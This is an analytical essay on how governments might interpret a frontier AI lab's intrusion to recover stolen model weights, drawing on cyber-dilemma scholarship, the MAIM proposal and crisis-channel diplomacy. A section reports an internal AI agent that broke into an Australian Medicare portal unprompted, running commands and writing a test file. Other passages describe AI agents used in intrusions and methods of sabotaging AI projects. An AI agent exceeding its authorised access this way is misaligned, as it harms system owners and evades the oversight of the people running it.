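A government that ordered the theft of the weights has reason to expect an attempt to recover them, so its leaders might initially put the probability that the intrusion is a recovery attempt at 50%. The officers who run the network may never have heard of the theft. They might put the probability at 1%, because a foreign company looking for its property in a defence ministry would seem odd. If both groups keep the other three readings in the same proportions as before, they will draw very different conclusions from the same narrow search.

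| Who is judging | Recovery | Spying | Sabotage of AI computing | Wider attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders who ordered the theft** | 70% | 16% | 13% | 1% |
| **Officers who know nothing of it** | 2% | 53% | 43% | 2% |

A trace can also reveal more to someone with secret knowledge. Suppose the intruder passes over a dozen of the ministry's own models and opens one file. The officers would see just a model file, but someone who knows it holds the stolen weights would struggle to explain the choice unless the lab or its government was pursuing them.

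The leaders' 70% may be too high, though. The lab has probably told its own government about the theft, and that government may want to see what the thieves are doing with the model or stop them from using it. A theft therefore also makes state spying and sabotage of AI computing more likely. Leaders who initially put recovery at 40%, spying at 30%, sabotage of AI computing at 25% and a wider attack at 5% would end with recovery at 57%. They would put sabotage of AI computing at 27%, almost the same as officials with no special knowledge of the theft.

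Leaders who correctly recognise that the lab came for its stolen weights may still deny it, because saying so publicly would mean admitting that they have the weights. They could keep quiet, or they could accuse the lab's government of spying or planning sabotage, which would explain the intrusion without mentioning the theft. After making that accusation, they might find it awkward to do nothing.

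Keeping the theft secret can also distort advice inside the government. If the officers report probable sabotage, a leader who knows that the theft explains the intrusion has to let the report stand or tell more people about the theft. In a crisis, the report might reach the cabinet while the explanation stayed with a few people in the intelligence service. Some of them would have a personal reason to prefer the sabotage reading, because the recovery reading would mean that their own operation had prompted the intrusion.

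The leaders may also know nothing about the weights. A contractor could have stolen them or bought them from a criminal, then stored them on a machine it rented to the ministry. Everyone in the government would then reason like the officers, and their denials would be sincere.

### How far the lab is from its state

In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Nina Kollars objects that the cybersecurity dilemma neglects "the agent's degree of separation from the state". Her objection applies directly to a lab. The older security dilemma involves doubts about a rival's intentions and about how well its weapons will work, and Kollars adds a third, about how closely the intruder is tied to the state. A government may have directed an intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. People with the skills to break in move between governments, security companies and their own projects, and they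 may act out of loyalty or for money, revenge or fun.

Her example is WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017. Investigators traced it to Lazarus Group, which has links to North Korea, but it was unclear how far the state had directed what looked like a criminal scheme to make money. Joseph Nye, who introduces the roundtable, mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army from nine to five and for themselves after hours.

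The worked example somewhat supports Kollars's suggestion that this doubt may restrain a target. The lab acts alone only under the recovery reading, so the chance that a state is behind the intrusion starts at 80% and falls to 63% after the narrow search. A minister who would retaliate against the lab's government only if at least 75% sure of its involvement would now hold back. Companies may not legally hack back, so if the lab did act alone, the minister also has milder options, such as asking the lab's government to prosecute.

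But that law can also make the target more suspicious. Lohn notes that states are the only attackers who can claim their offensive operations are legitimate. Officials who know the lab's staff would risk prison at home may conclude that someone in government promised not to prosecute.

Officials may also judge the lab by their own country's practices. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of Chinese contractors whose scanning and relay platforms the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. The clients of their employer, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, and the contractors' targets included NASA and the US Senate. An official whose own ministry hires such companies would probably find it natural to see an American lab as another contractor.

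A denial from the lab's government would not show that the lab acted on its own. Kollars points out that a state may direct an attack and then plausibly deny it, so an honest government and a lying one would give the same answer. Even a true denial would be worrying, because a government that did not send the lab may not know which networks the lab has entered and may be unable to stop it quickly. Two governments could agree to stop all their operations during a crisis while the lab went on searching.

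In his reply to Kollars, Buchanan is sceptical that individuals can match states. He notes that American agencies have had help from telecommunications companies, and that China used part of its censorship system to attack the software site GitHub in 2015. A frontier lab has neither advantage, but it has far more money and computing power than the hackers Kollars had in mind, and its models can do much of the hacking. A skilful intrusion is therefore weaker evidence of a state than it used to be. Hugging Face took the skill of OpenAI's agent as a sign that a frontier lab was responsible.

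Finding an AI agent in the network would not prove that a lab had sent it, because other people can use a lab's models. In July 2026, according to Lee, up to eight agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which analysed the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit.

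### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Officials inclined to suspect sabotage could find support in a well-known American proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and it calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

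Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Every other country is in danger if that state loses control of the AI, and the state may be able to dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they can, because AI projects are hard to protect from spies, hackers and missiles. A state that expects to be stopped should not start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes how the AI powers stand towards one another, and they also see it as a policy to maintain.

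They also give an example of an escalation ladder, in which each step is more serious than the one before. A lab's pursuit of its weights could resemble the first three steps.

| Step | Examples from the proposal | What the lab might do that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Espionage** | Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings | Enter the network and search for the model |
| **Covert sabotage** | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Copy part of a model to confirm a match, or corrupt it |
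| **Overt sabotage** | Cyber attacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | Delete the copies |
| **Physical attack** | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Nothing |
| **Broader hostilities** | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Nothing |

Stealing weights counts as covert sabotage on this ladder, although it is technically espionage. By that standard, the ministry took the second step when it stole the model, and a lab that deleted the copies would be taking the third, the last before physical attack.

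Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand the escalation ladder so that nobody misreads a cyber attack and escalates needlessly. But they also recommend that states develop more ways to attack AI projects, including poisoned data, corrupted weights and interference with the software that handles faulty chips. They see an advantage in training runs being unpredictable even without interference, because this helps hide many attacks. These aims conflict because a ministry that can't tell sabotage from ordinary failure may find an intruder near its AI servers and blame that intruder for every training run that failed in the past year.

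An official who took the proposal as a guide to American intentions might double the starting probability of sabotage of AI computing to 40%. The narrow search would then raise it to 50%, twice the figure for recovery. But the proposal also predicts spying on the AI servers, because a state has to learn what a rival is building before it can decide to sabotage it. If a spy is therefore as likely as a saboteur to search only those servers, the 50% falls to 41%.

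There are also reasons to give the proposal less weight. Its three authors don't speak for the US government. They also want states to spare ordinary AI services and attack only projects that threaten the balance of power. A ministry's use of a stolen model to sort photographs is not obviously such a project, though using the model to speed up its own AI research might be.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, well-funded, state-backed AI project would be to hackers. If such projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to deter them, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that threats of sabotage may be the default between AI powers, but argues that the arrangement can be stable only if each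 side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it.

Rivals who need to watch each other's AI projects will keep breaking into them, so a ministry would routinely find intruders. If rivals also need to be able to sabotage those projects, some of the intruders will be preparing to do it. If the ministry then improved its defences to keep everyone out, rivals might think its state was trying to escape the standoff.

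### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI company's agent broke into a friendly government's system, though the company had not told it to. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

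The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or arranged to keep its access.

The government took a long time to find out:

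- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of runs in which it had trained or tested agents.
- On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.
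- On 22 September OpenAI briefed officials. Until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the next day, after telephoning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken far too long to report it. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach utterly unacceptable but its impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. Marles said he was worried because the agent had behaved like someone who climbs a low fence without being asked to.

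The government treated the breach as a matter for law and regulation. It set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and in November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. OpenAI apologised and promised money for cyber defence and a local response taskforce, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

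None of the four readings fits this case, because nobody had decided to break in. A ministry that finds a lab's agent in its network now has to consider an accident as well. This would make little difference in the worked example, because an agent that had entered by accident while researching something else would seldom search only for model files. If the officials gave an accident a starting probability of 5%, and thought an accidental intruder had a 5% chance of searching so narrowly, the probability of an accident would end up below 1%. An accident would be more plausible if the intruder had opened a few unrelated files and never come back.

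Australia's mild reaction is weak evidence of how a rival would respond. Australia is an American ally, and its leaders had no reason to fear an American attack. The portal held statistics that the government has since published, whereas a command network holds secrets and controls forces. Australian agencies had missed the breach, and officials first heard of it from the company responsible, which offered evidence and a briefing, so they never had to work out the intruder's purpose from its traces. A lab pursuing its weights would try to stay hidden, and a rival that caught it would have less reason to believe its explanation.

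Even with OpenAI's help, Albanese misjudged at least part of the intrusion's purpose. He assumed the research into medicine spending was done for commercial reasons. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so probably no customer had asked for the research. The mistake did no harm between allies, but a rival government that found an agent running commands and writing a test file on a military server might well have taken the file as a rehearsal for sabotage.

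## Ways to make an intruder's purpose clearer

A government that has broken into a foreign ministry's network only to read its messages may want to tell the ministry so, especially in a crisis. But as Buchanan and Cunningham point out in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, admitting to an intrusion lets the target end it, and the ministry might not notice if the intruder later broke a promise to do nothing but spy.

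An intruder preparing an attack would make the same promise, so hearing it should leave the minister's estimate where it was. A signal helps only if an attacker would find it too expensive to send. Let B be the benefit of being believed, S the cost of the signal to a spy and A its cost to an attacker. Spies will send the signal and attackers won't when

S < B < A

If A is smaller than B, attackers will send it too. If S is larger than B, nobody will.

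In practice some attackers bluff and some spies stay silent. Suppose the minister in the earlier crisis example puts the chance of attack preparation at 40%. If 60% of spies and 10% of attackers would send a certain signal, receiving it lowers the minister's estimate to 10%.

### Networks that spies can do without

An agreement not to spy in power grids comes closest to meeting this condition. In *Shades of Cyber Grey*, Klimburg proposed that states make such an agreement informally, arguing that an implant in a grid was unlikely to yield important intelligence and could easily look like preparation for war. Spies would lose little by complying, but a government that wanted to be able to cause a blackout would lose that option.

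An agreement not to spy on power grids would reduce false alarms, but any intrusion still discovered would be more likely to be attack preparation. Suppose that of 100 intrusions into power grids, 70 are spying and 30 are attack preparation. If the agreement prevents 60 of the spying intrusions and none of the others, 30 of the remaining 40 are attack preparation. A target that found one should then put the chance of preparation at 75%, up from 30%. A spy who broke the agreement, or strayed into a grid through a supplier's network, would therefore be more likely to cause a crisis than before.

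The governments whose restraint matters most may be the least willing to agree to it. American agencies think China keeps access to American energy companies for use in a war, and American forces reportedly prepared in 2019 to attack Russia's grid. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed norms against damaging critical infrastructure, but those norms don't forbid spying on it.

Misreading an intrusion would do more harm in a nuclear command network, and Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals that both countries stay out of these systems. But spying on them might reveal whether the other side was about to launch, so S is high as well as A. The best hope for such a pledge is that B is also unusually large, because being believed could prevent a nuclear war. Even a government that intended to keep it could break it by accident, because some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional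 forces.

### Tools that can do less

A government can also choose methods that are harder to turn into an attack. Klimburg distinguishes between intercepting data on a cable, reading it in a database or an email account, and having code on the target's own device. The first two usually threaten only the secrecy of the data. An intruder with code on the device may also be able to interrupt, destroy or falsify messages. A government that relied on interception would give its rivals less reason to fear sabotage, but it would rarely get an adversary's unfinished malicious code, which defenders often want.

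A spy that needs an implant could build one that sends data out and accepts no instructions. The spy could not redirect this implant later, but nobody could use it to trigger an attack either. The ministry's technicians could confirm the design by taking the program apart. They could not confirm that it was the only implant, however, and an intruder with stolen passwords could install another.

In 2021 Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work proposed rules for "responsible cyber offense". They were responding to two large espionage campaigns, a Russian one that spread through SolarWinds software and a Chinese one against Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The Chinese intruders had left back doors that criminals could use too. The four wanted states to test their tools, avoid indiscriminate targeting, limit automation and secure their back doors against other intruders.

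These rules would make spying less harmful, but following them would reveal little about an intruder's purpose, because a careful attacker would follow them too. Stuxnet's makers, for example, tailored it closely to Iranian centrifuges, and it was still an attack. The rules are more useful for preventing accidents. In his interview with Defense One, Buchanan recounts Edward Snowden's claim that a mistake during an espionage operation caused a 2012 internet outage in Syria. Buchanan isn't sure the story is true, but a target that suffered such an outage would have trouble believing that the intruder had only been spying.

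Some intruders want the target to find their implants. The same interview begins with a *Washington Post* report that the Obama administration, responding to Russian interference in the 2016 election, had approved placing code in sensitive Russian systems where Moscow would detect it. The code was meant to deter further interference by showing that the United States could retaliate. Such code may credibly signal the ability to attack, but a Russian official who found it would have more reason to suspect that the next implant was also meant for attack, even if it was there only for espionage.

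### Approval from the top

Obama's 2012 directive, PPD-20, left operations with "significant consequences" to the president. Those consequences included deaths, serious damage to property or the economy, and harm to foreign policy. Committees of senior officials from several departments reviewed proposals, and a general on the Joint Staff said that "in effect, anyone could stop the process along the way".

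The target of an intrusion can't see who approved it, so this approval procedure couldn't show the target an intruder's purpose. But it probably kept American hackers out of some networks where an implant would have caused alarm. The White House also should have known about the riskiest intrusions if a foreign leader called to complain. After Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2018, a president was more likely to be unaware of an American implant and so to deny it sincerely.

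The military's current rules are hard to establish. The Biden administration began a review of the 2018 memorandum, NSPM-13, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The second Trump administration also planned to re-examine it, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, compares an August 2026 memorandum with NSPM-13 and doesn't suggest that the older one has lapsed, so commanders probably still have much of the freedom it gave them. Officials have also previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises offensive operations, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*.

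### Public doctrine and unilateral restraint

Governments can publish the principles behind their operations, but rivals have reason to doubt them. When Obama signed PPD-20, the White House released a fact sheet that stressed "exercising restraint" and did not mention offensive capabilities. The full directive, which Snowden leaked the following year, required agencies to identify targets of national importance and maintain the means to attack them.

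In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Force, which conducts the country's offensive cyber operations, described them as accountable, precise and calibrated. It also said that adversaries sometimes don't realise that a cyber operation is causing their problems, and that this ambiguity can add to the effect. A force that benefits from such ambiguity will find it hard to convince a target that an unexplained implant is harmless.

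Buchanan and Cunningham suggested that US Cyber Command explain how it manages the risk that a target will mistake spying for attack preparation. They thought an American example might help other countries manage the risk too. Teaching them in this way may be a better use of doctrine than trying to reassure them. They also suggested that scholars raise the problem with the Chinese military by discussing intrusions by third parties, so that neither side would have to discuss its own secret operations.

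Buchanan's 2017 book proposes steps that a state can take without waiting for an agreement, such as reporting software flaws to the companies that can fix them instead of saving them for intrusions. This is a real sacrifice, because no one can use a flaw to break in once it is repaired. But spies and attackers use the same flaws, so reporting them is better evidence of a government's general restraint than of the purpose of any one implant. Rivals also can't see which flaws the government keeps.

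Buchanan's proposal that states strengthen their own basic defences is more dependable, because it works even if they don't believe each other. Better defences reduce the need for defensive intrusions. They also make a state less vulnerable to whatever an undiscovered intruder is planning, so its leaders have less reason to assume the worst.

### Crisis channels

When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber operations. They had a general defence hotline, set up in 2008, and a line to China's Ministry of Public Security for cyber crime. The United States and Russia had three cyber links: between the White House and the Kremlin, between their nuclear risk reduction centres, and between their computer emergency response teams. Talks with China on military cyber operations had looked possible in 2013, and Chuck Hagel, then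 US secretary of defense, briefed Chinese officials on American cyber strategy in 2014. The effort collapsed after the United States indicted Chinese officers for industrial espionage that year.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum may matter more to a ministry with an implant in its command network, because the AI channel might not cover an intrusion by human hackers.

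*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover a runaway agent like the one OpenAI had in the Australian Medicare portal, but it is less clear whether it would cover stolen weights or a lab's attempt to recover them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government seems to have reported using the channel by early December.

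After the November meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement could prevent an automatic response to an intrusion, but it would not help people work out what the intruder wanted.

A message sent over a crisis channel is only a claim unless the other side can check it. A minister who called about the eleven-month-old implant could ask the intruder's government to shut it down within the hour, and technicians could see whether it stopped contacting the machine abroad. An attacker that complied would lose its access just when a war seemed likely, but a spy would also lose a good source and have to admit to owning the implant. An attacker with a second way in could comply and still attack. Even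 so, the request would give the minister a quick test that technicians could not run alone.

### A lab's alternatives to breaking in

Unlike a spy, a lab looking for its stolen weights can admit what it is looking for. It could therefore do any of the following instead of entering a foreign ministry's network.

| What the lab does | What it may gain | What the ministry would see | Main drawback |
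|---|---|---|---|
| **Stops at the edge of its own network** | A repaired leak, and evidence if the thieves publish or sell the model | Nothing | The stolen copy stays where it is |
| **Asks a host in a third country for help** | Records, or a copy of a relay server | Perhaps a relay machine going offline | The host may refuse, take weeks or warn its customer |
| **Tells the ministry openly** | A reply, and a record of the complaint | A letter | The thieves can move their copies |
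| **Hands the case to its government** | Diplomacy, prosecution, sanctions and intelligence | Whatever the government decides to do | The lab loses control of what happens next |

The lab can rule out being misread by the ministry only by stopping at the edge of its own network. It also gives up less by stopping there than it might seem, because deleting one copy would probably achieve little.

Help from a third country is most useful early in the trail, when the files have passed through a rented or hijacked server. But a ministry may also rent machines abroad. If a hosting company copied one of the ministry's machines for an American lab, it would be handing over a foreign government's data, and the ministry might blame both the host's government and the lab's.

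A lab can credibly signal its purpose by telling the ministry about the intrusion before anyone notices it. Suppose a lab has broken in and searched only the AI servers, so that officials would put the chance that the intruder is a company recovering its property at 37%, as in the earlier example. The lab then reports the intrusion before it is noticed, explains how it got in and lists every machine it touched. If officials think 30% of labs in that position would do this, but only 3% of spies, saboteurs and other attackers, their estimate rises to 85%. If the lab gives the same explanation after technicians have caught the intruder, the estimate stays at 37%, because at that point anyone might claim to be a lab looking for its property.

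OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach before Australian agencies had noticed it, which made its account easier to believe. A lab that had broken in on purpose would be confessing to a crime by disclosing the breach afterward, so it would do better to write to the ministry before entering its network. But if technicians later found an intruder near the AI servers, they would suspect the lab first, even if the intruder was someone else.

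### Handing the case to the government

Unlike the lab, a government can prosecute the thieves, impose sanctions or raise the theft with the other government's leaders. It can also check whether its own spies are already in the same network, and decide that a stolen model is not worth a crisis.

A defender might also break into the intruder's network. In August 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on foreign cyber criminals, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), which gave American companies a legal way to take part in some intrusions. Vetted companies may spy on or disrupt criminals' networks if officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments approve each operation in writing. The companies act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. Wiley concludes that the memorandum seems to avoid authorising private companies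 to hack back on their own.

A lab could not use this programme against a defence ministry, because the programme excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But officials are to assume that a foreign group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists economic espionage among common examples of the crimes involved. A lab in the programme might therefore get permission to follow its weights to a contractor's server. If it noticed that it had followed them into a ministry, it would have to stop and report that it had gone beyond what officials approved.

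The programme may not attract many labs. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives of large companies will accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. But the programme could still affect how foreign officials see every American company. An official who finds an American company in a ministry's network now has more reason to suspect that Washington sent it. Assuring the official that the company was only conducting "surveillance" would not help much, because the memorandum's definition of surveillance includes collecting information for later operations that disrupt or destroy systems.

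If the lab's government enters the ministry's network, the intrusion is an act of the state, even if the lab's engineers carry it out. International law generally attributes to a state what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. If the government's role became known, the target would no longer have the doubt that made the minister in the earlier example hold back.

The government may also want more than the lab does. Its agencies could enter to find the weights and stay to read military plans, as the NSA kept reading the files that Chinese hackers had stolen from the United Nations. A lab can ask for only diplomacy or a prosecution, but it can't stop the government from using its logs to break in once it has handed them over.
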